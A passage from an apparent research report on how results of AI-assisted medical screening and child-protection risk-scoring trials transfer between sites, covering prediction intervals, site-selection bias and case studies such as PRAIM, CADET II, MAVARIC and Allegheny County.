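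In their alternative, researchers first choose a target population, collect the features of a sample of its cases, and transport each trial's result to it separately. If the conditions for transport hold for every trial, cases with the same features should show the same effect in all of them. When the trials agree, researchers can pool the individual records and calculate one estimate for the target. In the screening example, both trials show an effect of 0.6 for first screens and 0.1 for repeat screens, so the estimate for a program with an equal mix is 0.35. Dahabreh, Robertson and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient and robust methods for causally interpretable meta-analysis*, develop further estimators for such collections of trials.

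Comparing trials can show that an assumption is false, but it cannot prove that the assumptions hold. The results of two trials might agree because both used experienced radiologists at university hospitals, and both results could be wrong for a small rural clinic.

Several trials together can also cover a target population that no single trial covers. Dahabreh and colleagues describe one trial of patients with mild high blood pressure and another of patients with severe high blood pressure. Combined, the two can provide an estimate for a clinic that treats both groups, if each trial's results apply to the clinic's patients with the same severity. Similarly, a trial of first screens in one country and a trial of repeat screens in another could be combined for a program that does both.

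This wider coverage leaves the researchers without their check, because the two trials have no similar cases to compare. If review appears to help more at first screens, the cause might be the type of screen or better radiologists in the first trial. Trials that overlap are more useful here, even if each one adds less coverage.

The trials must also have compared the same things. For most examinations, MASAI compared one reader using AI with two readers without it, while the Canadian polyp trial compared software alone with software plus a doctor. Reweighting cannot make their results estimates of the same quantity. If trials made the same comparison and their results still differ after researchers have matched their cases, the remaining difference probably comes from reviewers, workflows, software or unrecorded features. A new site will have its own version of all four, so the range of results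 expected there should be at least as wide as the range across the trials.

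## How much do results differ between screening sites and programs?

Two hospitals in one national program can get quite different results from the same software. Bergan, Larsen and colleagues (2024), in *AI performance by mammographic density in a retrospective cohort study*, ran Transpara 1.7.0 on past mammograms from Stavanger and Bergen in Norway. The software gave its top score to 290 of the 306 cancers that radiologists had found in Stavanger (95%) and 327 of the 382 in Bergen (86%). If radiologists had read only the examinations with the top score, they would have missed 5% of these cancers in Stavanger and 14% in Bergen.

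Chance alone would rarely produce a gap that large. Both hospitals used GE mammography machines, but the study covers two GE models, and Bergen's data end in 2015 while Stavanger's continue to 2019. Whatever the cause, a trial in Stavanger would have made reading the lower-scoring examinations look much less useful than it was in Bergen.

### From the average site to the next one

Suppose ten sites each compare human review with the algorithm alone, and review finds 1.15 times as many true cases on average. Statisticians usually analyze the logarithm of such a ratio, because doubling and halving are then equally far from no effect. On the log scale, the average has a standard error of 0.04. The between-site standard deviation, which measures how much the true effect varies between sites, is 0.12, so the between-site variance is 0.12² = 0.0144.

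The 95% confidence interval for the average ratio runs from 1.06 to 1.24. It shows that review finds more cases on average across sites like these. An eleventh site needs to know what might happen there, which calls for a prediction interval:

**Prediction interval = exp[ ln(average ratio) ± t × √(standard error² + between-site standard deviation²) ]**

The multiplier t is 2.31 for ten sites, larger than the usual 1.96 because ten sites give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation. The prediction interval runs from 0.86 to 1.54. At the new site, review might find anywhere from 14% fewer true cases to 54% more, and the chance that it finds fewer is about 15%.

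Larger trials at the same ten sites would hardly help, because most of the standard error comes from having only ten sites. Even with unlimited cases, it would fall only from 0.040 to 0.038. With 100 such sites, the confidence interval would narrow to 1.12–1.18, but the prediction interval for a new site would still be 0.91–1.46, because the sites really do differ. To predict the new site's result more precisely, researchers have to find out which features make the sites differ and measure them there.

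### Why do most trials miss this variation?

One unit in Malmö read all of MASAI's mammograms, so the trial cannot show how results vary between reading units. Even a trial at three sites provides little information about this variation. If the true effects at three sites were known exactly and had a standard deviation of 0.12, the 95% confidence interval for the standard deviation across all sites would run from 0.06 to 0.75. With ten sites it would run from 0.08 to 0.22, and with 30 from 0.10 to 0.16.

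Each site's estimated effect is also uncertain, especially when the disease is rare. In the example, every site's ratio has a standard error of 0.04. In breast screening, a standard error that small would require about 1,250 cancers in each arm, or more than 400,000 women per site. A more realistic site with 20,000 women would find about 60 cancers in each arm, giving a standard error of 0.18. The sites' results would then vary widely even if review were equally useful at all of them.

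Researchers often test whether results vary more than chance would explain, and report no significant heterogeneity. If the true standard deviation is 0.12, the usual test would detect the variation only about 22% of the time with ten sites of 20,000 women, and 16% of the time with five. A non-significant result is therefore likely even when review might be harmful at the next site. The estimated standard deviation, with its confidence interval, is much more informative than the test.

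Trial sites also tend to be more alike than ordinary programs because they all use the same protocol, software version and training. This makes the average result easier to interpret, but sites that later adopt the software will make their own choices about all three.

### PRAIM's 12 German sites

PRAIM, reported in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, is the largest multi-site study of AI in breast screening. It included 461,818 women at 12 German sites between July 2021 and February 2023, and its 119 radiologists read images from five manufacturers' mammography machines. The study was not randomized. Two radiologists read each examination, and each chose whether to open it in an ordinary viewer or in one with AI software from the German company Vara. An examination counted toward the AI group if at least one of them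 used the AI viewer.

The software tagged more than half of the examinations as normal. It also had a feature that Vara calls a safety net. If a radiologist cleared an examination that the software had rated highly suspicious, a warning appeared and pointed to the suspicious area. Radiologists saw 2,233 of these warnings and accepted 1,077, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses.

After statistical adjustment, detection was 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.7 in the control group, an increase of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). Recalls were almost equal, at 37.4 and 38.3 per 1,000. Before adjustment, the detection rates were 6.4 and 6.0, a difference of about 8%. Much of the reported benefit therefore depends on the adjustment.

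Some radiologists often switched viewers after reading the examinations tagged normal, which left more of the suspicious cases in the control group, so the team had to adjust the results. They used overlap weighting, which gives the most weight to groups of readers who used both viewers regularly and little to those who almost always or almost never used the AI. The 17.6% therefore mainly describes radiologists who switched back and forth. A program that requires everyone to use the software could get a different result, even in Germany.

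The team's checks found no sign of remaining bias, but radiologists may have chosen a viewer for reasons that nobody recorded. The software also had ten updates during the study, three of them to the AI models.

The increase in detection was between 12% and 23% in every subgroup of age, breast density and screening round. This suggests that the effect is similar for different kinds of women, but it does not show how much the effect varied between the 12 sites. An average site contributed about 240 cancers. Even if these were split evenly between the groups, the site's detection ratio would have a standard error of about 0.13, so real differences between sites would be hard to see.

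### What did readers find among AI-cleared mammograms?

PRAIM also gives direct evidence of what human readers add after an algorithm has cleared a case, because radiologists still read the examinations tagged as normal. In the AI group, they found 20 cancers among 154,891 of these examinations, or 0.13 per 1,000. They recalled 1,905 women, about 95 for each cancer found, compared with about 7 per cancer in the AI group as a whole. In the control group, readers found 25 cancers among 107,164 examinations that the software would have tagged as normal, or 0.23 per 1,000, with about 46 recalls per cancer.

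Norway has the largest comparable dataset. Hovda, Larsen and colleagues (2025), in *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system, including 1,017,208 mammography screening examinations*, ran Vara's software on past examinations from ten centers where two radiologists had read each examination. They calculated what the software would have missed if it had cleared the lowest-scoring 50%, 70%, 80% or 90% of examinations. Bergan and colleagues did a similar calculation for Stavanger and Bergen, treating examinations with Transpara scores of 1 to 5 as cleared.

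In France, a second radiologist reads only the mammograms that the first has judged normal. *Impact of artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening with mammography* reports that these second readers can find up to 9% of cancers. In *AI triage tool slashes breast cancer screening workloads by 77%*, Murphy reports that Benoît Mesurolle and colleagues applied AI to 55,589 past French examinations. Murphy credits the AI with 183 additional recalls, which led to the detection of 12 additional cancers, only one of them in the group that the software rated low risk. But the recalls presumably came from the second readers, since software applied to old images could not have recalled anyone. RT Medical's summary of the same study gives the rate of interval cancers.

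| Program | Share cleared | Cleared examinations | Cancers readers found | Found per 1,000 cleared | Interval cancers per 1,000 cleared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, AI group | 59% | 154,891 | 20 | 0.13 | Not measured |
| Germany, control group | 53% | 107,164 | 25 | 0.23 | Not measured |
| Norway, ten centers | 50% | 508,604 | 21 | 0.04 | 0.67 |
| Norway, ten centers | 70% | 712,046 | 107 | 0.15 | 0.88 |
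| Norway, ten centers | 90% | 915,487 | 423 | 0.46 | 1.22 |
| Norway, Stavanger and Bergen | 55% | 55,150 | 15 | 0.27 | 0.80 |
| France, second readers only | 77% | About 42,600 | 1 | 0.02 | 0.47 |

The highest rate in the table is about 20 times the lowest. Much of this variation comes from how researchers defined and counted cases, so readers cannot use the figures to rank programs.

The threshold has a large effect. At the ten Norwegian centers, readers found 11 times as many cancers per 1,000 cleared examinations when the software cleared 90% as when it cleared 50%. The averages greatly understate the cancer rate among the examinations added at each further step. Going from 80% to 90% would add about 102,000 examinations to the cleared group. Radiologists had found 223 cancers in those examinations, or 2.2 per 1,000, compared with an average of 0.46 per 1,000 across all examinations cleared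 at 90%.

Thresholds do not explain all the differences. The software cleared similar shares in the two Norwegian studies (50% and 55%), but the rate was about six times as high in Stavanger and Bergen. The studies used different software, and Hovda and colleagues found that Vara's software also performed somewhat worse on GE machines, the only make in the other study. An older Swedish simulation suggests that results can also differ between countries. According to AuntMinnie's *AI software can cut screening mammography workload*, leaving the lowest-scoring 70% unread would have missed 0.3% of the cancers found at screening, compared with 1.8% at the ten Norwegian centers. At 80%, the figures were closer (2.6% and 3.3%).

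Some studies choose the threshold on data from the same population they test it on, which makes the result look better than it would elsewhere. A Dutch study split 41,469 examinations in half, chose thresholds on one half and tested them on the other. AuntMinnieEurope's *Hybrid AI reading shows success in breast cancer screening* shows the only screen-detected cancer that the AI would have missed under one version of the strategy. Testing on separate women avoids one kind of overconfidence, but both halves came from the same program, so the result is weak evidence of how the thresholds would work in another.

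### Do readers look less carefully at cleared cases?

The two German groups used the same software and included similar women, but readers in the control group found cancer almost twice as often in examinations the software had cleared. At the control group's rate, readers would have found about 36 cancers in the AI group's cleared examinations instead of 20.

Radiologists who saw the "normal" tag may have looked less carefully. If so, a trial in which readers cannot see the algorithm's opinion would overstate how many cancers they find when they can see it. Alternatively, radiologists who noticed something suspicious might have switched to the ordinary viewer, which would have moved some cancers into the control group. The difference could also be due to chance, since the 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two rates runs from about 0.31 to 1.00. The counts are unadjusted, and PRAIM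 was not designed to separate these explanations.

The number of readers also matters. Of the 107 cancers that the software would have cleared at Norway's 70% threshold, 40 had a score of "negative" from one radiologist and only "probably benign" from the other. A single reader could easily have missed many of these. But both radiologists found 12 of the 107 at least moderately suspicious, so the software also misses some cancers that people do not find difficult.

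France's figure is very low because the first reader had already picked out the cancers that were easiest to see, which left few for the second reader to find. de Vries and colleagues found a similar result in Aberdeen, where skipping the second reading when the first reader and the AI both cleared a woman lost none of the program's cancers. Neither result shows what would happen if nobody read the cleared examinations.

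A low yield can also mean that readers missed most of the cancers. At the 70% threshold in Norway, radiologists found 107 cancers in the cleared group, but another 625 women in that group later had an interval cancer, so the radiologists had caught only 15% of the 732 cancers. Some of the rest were probably too small to see at the time or had not yet formed, but others may have been visible. If so, better readers would have made review more valuable than it appears in the table.

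The time between screens affects the numbers of both screen-detected and interval cancers. Norway invites women every two years. In a program with a three-year gap, more cancers would have time to grow before each screen, and the count of interval cancers would cover an extra year. Before comparing its rates with those in these studies, a program should therefore match the share of cases cleared, the number of readers and the length of follow-up.

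### How alike are centers within one country?

The ten Norwegian centers follow the same national program, but they recalled between 1.9% and 4.2% of women and found between 4.9 and 6.6 cancers per 1,000. After a rough allowance for chance, the standard deviation between centers is about 9% for cancers found and 23% for recalls. These differences arose in ordinary screening, before any center used AI. They suggest that, at least in this program, an estimate of cancers found may carry over better between centers than an estimate of false alarms.

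Results agreed more closely in ARIES, a simulation with data from three UK centers. *Assessing artificial intelligence in breast screening with stratified results* (Oberije, Currie and colleagues, 2025) used 306,839 past examinations to test AI as a second reader. In the workflow shown below, as in one of the Aberdeen simulations, the AI replaced the second reader whenever it agreed with the first.

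| | North London | North and East Devon | Gateshead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examinations | 189,257 | 65,839 | 51,743 |
| Cancers found per 1,000, two readers | 8.9 | 8.9 | 6.6 |
| Change with AI | −0.19 | −0.08 | −0.10 |
| Women recalled, two readers | 5.0% | 5.0% | 3.3% |
| Women recalled, with AI | 4.5% | 4.6% | 3.2% |
| Reading workload saved | 41.0% | 42.9% | 43.7% |

The drop in cancers detected was small at every center and within the study's non-inferiority margin of 5%. Workload also fell by similar amounts. Recalls fell clearly in London and Devon but hardly at all in Gateshead, where they were already low. A workflow that removes needless recalls helps less at a center that has few of them.

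The agreement between centers is encouraging, especially because the team fixed the software version and thresholds before the analysis. But the team assumed, as in the Aberdeen simulations, that readers would decide as they did without AI. ARIES therefore could not detect an important source of variation, which would arise if London's radiologists trusted the software and Gateshead's did not. Several members of the team also worked for the companies behind the software.

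Incomplete records can also make sites appear to differ. In the ARIES data, North London has 0.8 interval cancers per 1,000 examinations and Devon has 2.1. London's readers might have missed fewer cancers, but incomplete records in London would produce the same pattern. A comparison of review at the two centers would first have to rule out incomplete records.

### The range across published studies

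*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* (2026) pooled 14 evaluations of software working alone, covering 1.2 million examinations, and measured accuracy by the area under the curve. The average was 0.890, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.858 to 0.915. The prediction interval was much wider, from 0.731 to 0.960, so software in a new program could be almost perfectly accurate, or it could be less accurate than a typical radiologist.

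The review could not explain most of this variation. Newer studies were no more accurate than older ones, and studies with an artificially high share of cancers gave the same average as studies of ordinary screening. Results differed most by region, averaging 0.928 in four European studies, 0.906 in four North American ones and 0.840 in six from elsewhere. But three of the four European studies tested software developed on European data, so the difference may come from the match between software and population rather than from geography itself.

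Differences in accuracy between programs imply differences in the value of review. Nine of the studies reported sensitivity at a particular threshold, with an average of 73.3%, and the variation between them suggests that most programs would fall somewhere between 45% and 90%. At a prevalence of 6 per 1,000, the reviewer from the earlier examples, who catches half of the missed cases and overturns 2% of correct flags, would add about 1.6 true cases per 1,000 people if sensitivity were 45% and 0.2 if it were 90%. Some of the variation in sensitivity comes from the studies' different thresholds, which a program can control, but the calculation also leaves out all differences between reviewers.

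Compared with reading without AI, recalls fell by about 20% in a Danish program and a US practice but rose by 13% in a Spanish program. The average ratio of recalls with AI to recalls without it was 0.95 across six studies (95% confidence interval 0.81 to 1.12). A rough calculation from the six results gives a prediction interval from about 0.6 to 1.4, so a new program cannot tell from the average whether to hire more assessment staff or fewer. The review attributes the differences to thresholds and arbitration rules.

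To separate the causes of these differences, the review proposes a trial that randomly assigns whole screening units in several countries. Every unit would use the same software version, threshold and arbitration rule, so these could not explain any remaining variation. The trial would need many units to measure that variation well, and its results would apply most directly to programs willing to adopt the same rules.

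### Colonoscopy in trials and in routine use

In colonoscopy, results differ by type of study. Computer-aided detection software marks possible polyps on the screen while the doctor examines the bowel. Studies usually measure the share of patients in whom the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Soleymanjahi, Huebner and colleagues (2024) pooled 44 randomized trials in *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy for Polyp Detection*. Doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of patients with the software and 36.7% without it, a ratio of 1.21 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 1.28).

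*Lack of Effectiveness of Computer Aided Detection for Colorectal Neoplasia* (Patel, Mori and colleagues, 2024) pooled eight non-randomized studies, which are closer to routine use than randomized trials. The ratio was 1.11 (confidence interval 0.97 to 1.28), so the benefit was not statistically significant.

The trial and routine-use estimates are compatible, so they don't show that the software works in trials but fails in practice. Dividing the trdials' ratio by the routine-use ratio gives 1.09, with a confidence interval from about 0.94 to 1.26. The trials may have overstated the routine benefit by a quarter, or not at all. Doctors in a trial know when the software is on, and may search more carefully because researchers are counting what they find. Routine-use estimates may also be biased, because the studies often compare different periods or different patients.

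Breast screening shows the opposite pattern. The 2026 review's average detection ratio was 1.22 in five non-randomized studies and 1.13 in three randomized or paired trials, although the second figure is very uncertain. A site therefore cannot estimate its routine results by reducing a trial's result by a standard amount. Both sets of studies measure what software adds to a doctor's work. At most, they show how much results can vary with the setting, and the results of trials of what doctors add to software could vary just as much.

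### Which sites take part?

A prediction interval applies to sites that resemble those in the studies, and participating sites are rarely a random sample. PRAIM's 12 sites had all adopted Vara's software. Hospitals that volunteer for trials probably have more interested staff and better computer systems than those that don't. The average has site-selection bias if the sites that take part would have had different results from the rest anyway.

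The standard demonstration comes from letters that the company Opower sent to American households, comparing their energy use with their neighbors'. Hunt Allcott (2015), in *Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation*, studied 111 randomized trials of these letters, with 8.6 million households. Allcott used detailed data from the first 10 sites to predict the savings at the next 101, and the predictions were substantially too high. Utilities in areas with more environmentalists had tended to join first, and their customers responded more strongly. Utilities also started with the households that used the most energy and so had more to save.

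All of those trials were randomized, and the first ten covered several parts of the country. Randomization made each result valid for its own site but did not affect which sites joined. Statistical adjustment for household features did not remove the bias either.

Suppose, for example, that across all programs, review finds 1.05 times as many true cases as the algorithm alone, with a between-site standard deviation of 0.12. If only the programs with above-average results take part in trials, their average is about 1.15 and their standard deviation is about 0.07. With many such trials, the prediction interval would run from 1.00 to 1.33. Review would then seem almost certain not to lose cases, even though the range for all programs is 0.83 to 1.33.

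Trials at volunteer sites could overstate or understate the value of human review elsewhere. If the volunteer sites have unusually skilled radiologists, their trials will overstate what review catches at other sites. If they have newer machines that suit the software, the algorithm will miss fewer cancers, and review will look less useful than it would be at a site with older equipment. Underestimating review is the more dangerous error for a program that wants to stop reading cases the algorithm has cleared. Researchers can look for both errors by recording which sites declined to take part and comparing their machines, staffing and recall rates with those of the volunteers.

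## What happened when programs relied on trials run elsewhere?

Screening programs and child-protection agencies rarely find a trial from sites like their own, so they have often had to act on results from elsewhere. Five fields have enough later evidence to compare the original results with what happened in a new setting. Some transfers worked, and in others only part of the system carried over.

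### Computer-aided mammography

Long before current AI, computer-aided detection (CAD) programs marked suspicious spots on mammograms, and a radiologist decided which marks mattered. US regulators approved CAD in 1998, and Medicare, the federal health insurance program mainly for older people, was paying for it by 2002. American radiologists used it for 74% of mammograms in 2008, according to *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Breast Imaging*.

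The strongest trial in favor of CAD, CADET II, was run in England and published that same year. *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008), by Fiona Gilbert and colleagues, reports that the trial randomly assigned 31,057 women at three centers to double reading, to one reader with CAD, or to both. About 28 of every 30 women had their mammograms read both ways. In that group, two readers found 199 cancers and one reader with CAD found 198. Recalls were slightly more common with CAD (3.9% against 3.4%).

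Of the 227 cancers detected, both strategies found 170, double reading found 29 that the reader with CAD missed, and the reader with CAD found 28 that double reading missed. These 57 tumors had similar characteristics whichever strategy found them, so the cancers gained by replacing double reading with a reader using CAD seem to have roughly offset those lost. The trial did not count cancers that both strategies missed.

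American studies of routine use were much less favorable. Joshua Fenton and colleagues studied community clinics between 1998 and 2002 and found that CAD made radiologists less accurate. AuntMinnie's *NEJM study finds single reading with mammo CAD matches double reading* (2008) reports that false alarms rose without a significant gain in sensitivity. A 2011 study had similar results, and Lehman and colleagues (2015) also found no gain in accuracy.

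Part of the explanation is that the studies made different comparisons. Double reading is uncommon in the United States, as The Doctor's Channel's *Computer help may eliminate need for double reading of mammograms* points out. The American studies therefore compared one reader with CAD to one reader without it. CADET II had no group with a single unaided reader. An American clinic that cited the trial as a reason to buy CAD would have been relying on evidence about replacing a second reader it did not have. (Most American clinics had adopted CAD before the trial reported, so they must have relied on other evidence.)

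The different comparisons probably don't fully explain why CADET II and the American studies had different results. In the English data that Cooper and colleagues analyzed, first readers found about 91% as many cancers as the whole process did. If the same was true in CADET II, a single reader without CAD would have found about 180 cancers, and the software added about 18, or 0.6 per 1,000 women. American radiologists do not seem to have gained as much from CAD. They may have responded differently to the software's marks, or the American studies, which were not randomized, may have compared clinics that differed in other ways.

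The American evidence was also mixed. *Breast screening trial favors computer-aided detection* (Diagnostic Imaging, 2008) reports an evaluation of nearly a quarter of a million mammograms in which reading with CAD was more sensitive than double reading and led to fewer recalls. None of these studies isolates the reason their results differ.

### Cervical smears that nobody reads

In cervical screening, a laboratory worker searches a slide for abnormal cells. *Digital Imaging in Cytopathology* describes two ways to automate the search. A machine can screen slides without a person, or it can pick out the most suspicious areas for a person to examine. According to the review, the second approach led to higher productivity and, ultimately, higher sensitivity.

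*MAVARIC* (Kitchener, Blanks and colleagues, 2011) tested manual and machine-assisted reading on samples from 72,837 women in Greater Manchester, England. The trial randomly assigned a third of the samples to manual reading alone and the rest to both methods. If the two readings disagreed, doctors acted on the worse result, so no woman's care depended on the machine alone.

Workers read 60% to 80% more slides per day with the machine's help but found 8% fewer cases of moderate or severe precancerous change (95% confidence interval 5% to 15%). In most of the missed cases, the machine had shown the abnormal cells and the worker had not recognized them. Workers also found assisted reading more monotonous. Kitchener and colleagues advised against adopting it.

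The machine did better when it cleared slides without a reader. One of the two systems in the trial labeled 22% of slides as needing no further review, and these contained only 3.1% of the precancers that the trial detected. If precancer was as common with this system as in the trial overall, leaving those slides unread would have meant missing about 0.45 cases per 1,000 women, or roughly one for every 500 unread slides. Kitchener and colleagues judged this use very reliable and expected it to save money, even if laboratories kept a quick manual check.

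A laboratory that judged the technology by the results of its assisted readers would therefore have rejected the part that worked. In this trial, the weak point was how readers responded to correct prompts, a step that doesn't exist for slides nobody reads.

Later software has done better with assisted reading. *The artificial intelligence‐assisted cytology diagnostic system in large‐scale cervical cancer screening*, a 2020 study of 0.7 million women, found higher sensitivity with AI than with manual reading. Cytologists also confirmed more than 99% of the results that the AI classified as normal. Most slides are normal, though, so this percentage would be high even if the software could not detect abnormalities. In Manchester, where about 5.5% of results were not negative, cytologists would have confirmed about 94% of the results from a machine that called every slide normal.

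### Diabetic eye screening in Scotland and England

Diabetes can damage the retina for years before a person notices any loss of sight, so screening programs photograph the eyes of people with diabetes. Scotland started its national program in 2003 (Zachariah, Wykes and Yorston, 2015, *The Scottish Diabetic Retinopathy Screening programme*). At first, people did all three levels of grading. A trainee looked for any disease, a trained screener decided whether the patient might need treatment, and an ophthalmologist confirmed the decision.

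Software has since taken over most of the first level of grading. *Design, recruitment, and baseline characteristics of the LENS trial* (2024) reports that image analysis software typically flags photographs as showing disease, and that junior and senior graders then examine those. People whose photographs the software does not flag can therefore get a normal result that no human grader has checked.

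Scotland switched to automated grading knowing that people were somewhat more accurate. In a comparison described in *Blindness and visual impairment due to retinal diseases*, a 2009 conference report, manual grading found more cases, at a cost of £4,000 for each additional one. MAVARIC's estimates for manual reading of smears were similar, at £2,500 to £5,000 per extra precancer. A missed case does more harm in some conditions than in others, so a similar cost per extra case can justify automation in one program and human review in another.

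England could not simply copy Scotland's arrangement, because it takes two photographs of each eye and Scotland takes only one. Tufail and colleagues (2017) tested three automated systems on images from 20,258 people in the English program. Two detected about 94% and 85% of the cases that needed referral or could not be graded. The third, iGradingM, which Scotland had adopted, classified every person's images as diseased or ungradable, probably because it could not process England's second photograph, which is centered on the optic disc.

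This failure was easy to notice and would have harmed nobody, because the software would have sent every patient to a human grader. If it had cleared too many people instead, a program might have needed years of follow-up to discover the error.

In England, people still do the first reading. *A Roadmap for National Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Croatia* (2026) describes how trained graders there read every case, other graders check positive or uncertain results, and ophthalmologists settle disagreements. So two neighboring countries with similar health services have kept different kinds of review for the same disease.

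### Tuberculosis: carrying over the software without its threshold

In 2021 the World Health Organization recommended allowing software to replace human readers of digital chest X-rays in tuberculosis screening for people aged 15 and over. Clinics in many places with high rates of the disease have no radiologist, so without software the X-rays might go unread. The recommendation is conditional and rests on low-certainty evidence, according to *Beyond overall accuracy* (2026).

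The software gives each X-ray a score. People who score above a threshold usually have a laboratory test for the bacteria, so the software does not make the final diagnosis. People who score below it may get no further test, so the choice of threshold is critical. Some manufacturers supply a preset threshold, but *The rise of artificial intelligence reading of chest X-rays* explains that users generally have to set their own and that the WHO provides a protocol for this.

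Experience in several countries supports that advice. *Early user perspectives on using computer-aided detection software* reports that teams in South Africa and Bangladesh found different score distributions and ideal thresholds, which varied by place, product and even version of the same product. The London breast-screening team also had this problem when new images raised its software's scores. Early programs in Zambia and Pakistan used preset thresholds, but with different software versions, so other countries could learn little from them.

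Differences in people's health, as well as in equipment, can shift the scores. *Artificial Intelligence for Tuberculosis Screening and Detection* (2026) notes that people who have had tuberculosis before may get high scores when they are well, while the disease can look unusual in people with HIV and in older adults. The best threshold also depends on a program's aims, so one product can have several defensible thresholds in the same country. *Computer-aided detection of tuberculosis from chest radiographs in a tuberculosis prevalence survey* compared 12 products on data from South Africa and looked for the thresholds that would meet four different targets: 90% sensitivity, 80% sensitivity, 70% specificity, and flagging 10% of X-rays.

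Setting a threshold locally takes a lot of data. If 5 people per 1,000 have tuberculosis, a program has to run laboratory tests on about 10,000 people to find 50 cases. If 45 of those 50 score above the chosen threshold, the estimated sensitivity is 90%, with a 95% confidence interval from 78% to 97%.

Testing only people with suspicious X-rays is cheaper but can make the software look more sensitive than it is, because nobody finds the cases it missed. *Performance of universal and stratified computer-aided detection thresholds* (2025) reports that many studies tested people without symptoms this way, and that most of the others took place in clinics for people who already had symptoms. Evidence is therefore scarce for people with mildly abnormal X-rays and no symptoms, some of whom a screening program would leave untested.

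In 2025, the WHO updated its position and reported that six products had met its standards in independent assessments, but it still set no universal threshold. Programs continue to set their own, as in Manila's Tondo district (*Computer-aided detection pragmatic threshold calibration in TB active case finding*, 2026).

### Child-protection screening

When someone reports a concern about a child, a child-protection agency has to decide quickly whether to send an investigator. In August 2016, Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, gave its hotline workers a tool that uses the family's government records to score each report from 1 to 20. At first the score reflected both the risk of another report and the risk that the child would be removed from home. In *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* (2024), the county's Department of Human Services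 explains that it later dropped the risk of another report from the score, because a high score could reflect something other than serious abuse or neglect.

The county's own evidence was mixed. *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool* (Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince, 2019) compared about 31,000 children from before the tool was introduced with about 34,000 from after. With the tool, a larger share of investigations led to further action or were followed by a new report within 60 days, which suggests that workers were choosing better which cases to investigate. Part of that gain faded, and accuracy may have fallen slightly among children whom workers did not investigate.

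*Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool for Allegheny County* (Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince, 2023) found that, with a later version of the tool, removals from home within 180 days of an investigated report fell by 2.7 percentage points. But the county changed other policies at the same time and COVID-19 disrupted reporting, so the tool's own effect is uncertain.

Other places adopted Allegheny's method anyway. Oregon adapted it, according to Oregon DHS's *Safety at Screening report*, and later dropped its tool. Douglas County, Colorado, began a randomized trial of its own version in February 2019, according to the Centre for Social Data Analytics' *Douglas County Decision Aid*. The most informative test was in another large Colorado county, where Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together*, randomly varied whether workers could see a similar tool's score for 4,681 children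 between November 2020 and March 2022.

| | Allegheny County | Colorado trial county |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | A hotline worker, with a supervisor's approval | A team of about five, unanimously |
| What happens at the highest scores | Investigation by default, which supervisors can override | The team decides as usual |
| Black children | Involved in over half of reports | About 4% of children in the trial |
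| Main evidence | Before-and-after comparisons | Randomized trial |

Grimon and Mills tracked the kinds of hospital visits that often accompany abuse or neglect. When workers could see the score, a combined index of these visits was 0.05 standard deviations lower (p = 0.046). Hospital visits for injuries fell by 21%, though this result was just short of statistical significance at the 5% level (p = 0.068).

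The number of investigations did not change, and the teams did not send more investigators to high-scoring families. They seem to have chosen better among families with similar scores. Among children with the top score whom teams did not investigate, later harm was about 0.6 standard deviations above average if the team had not seen the score, and 0.1 above if it had. The teams' notes suggest a reason, since workers who had the score wrote more about who had custody and what had changed recently, perhaps because they spent less effort piecing together a family's history.

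The tool apparently worked differently in Allegheny than in Colorado. In *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026) found that it reduced Allegheny's 11-percentage-point gap in investigation rates between Black and white children by 3.3 points. Most of the change was among high-risk reports, where investigation was the default. In Colorado, the gap narrowed among low-scoring children, although the trial included only 170 Black children. A county that copied the tool without the default should therefore not expect Allegheny's pattern.

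A similar workflow does not guarantee a similar result either. Haim and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, studied a large county in the western United States that also used teams. For technical reasons, its teams could see the score in morning sessions but not in afternoon ones. The score led them to investigate fewer low-risk reports, had no clear effect on higher-risk ones, and mattered less as time went on. (Vaithianathan led the development of the Allegheny and Colorado tools, so this is not a case of a critic finding fault.)

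Eiermann (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Scoring and Welfare State Contact Among US Children*, studied 121 counties where workers used risk scores during investigations, after hotline screening. Workers confirmed about 1% fewer cases of maltreatment overall but more among poor and high-risk children, and the effects varied between counties. Children were no less likely to have maltreatment confirmed again later. Because these tools inform a different decision, the results provide little evidence about hotline screening.

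None of these studies had an automated-only arm. Grimon and Mills instead estimated what would have happened if investigators had automatically been sent to the 30% of children with the highest algorithm scores. Under assumptions that favored the algorithm, teams with the tool still did slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant when the benefits of an investigation were set at realistic levels. Grimon and Mills overstate this result in their summary when they write that people and the algorithm together would outperform automation. Their estimate also suggests that using the algorithm alone would have led to investigations of more Hispanic and low-income families.

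Human reviewers in Colorado had an advantage that reviewers elsewhere might lack, because the algorithm did not use the new allegation. State law requires an investigation after a clear report of sexual abuse, even if the family has no history and a low score, and a person who reads the report easily catches such a case. If another county's tool also analyzed the report's text, workers there would have less to add, and the Colorado trial would probably overstate the value of their review.

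### What the cases have in common

None of the five cases cleanly tests whether results transfer, because none repeated the same comparison in a second place. The American mammography studies used a different control group from CADET II, and Allegheny's before-and-after results covered different outcomes from the Colorado trial. Some apparent failures to transfer probably reflect differences in the questions studied.

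Software could often still sort cases when it was used at a new site. The smear machine's clearances were reliable in Manchester, and Colorado's risk score predicted hospital visits its developers had never seen. Tuberculosis software could be useful in many countries once programs reset the threshold. The Scottish retinal software was the exception, and it failed because it received a kind of image it was not designed for. A site can discover such a problem in days by running the software on its own cases.

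People's responses were harder to predict. Laboratory workers in Manchester missed abnormal cells that were in front of them when a machine helped them. Child-protection teams in Colorado improved even though they did not follow the score closely. American radiologists gained little from marks that had seemed useful in England. In Manchester and Colorado, it took randomized trials with thousands of cases to discover how people responded. Experience with the software alone would not have revealed any of these responses.

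## When does one program's result justify removing review at another?

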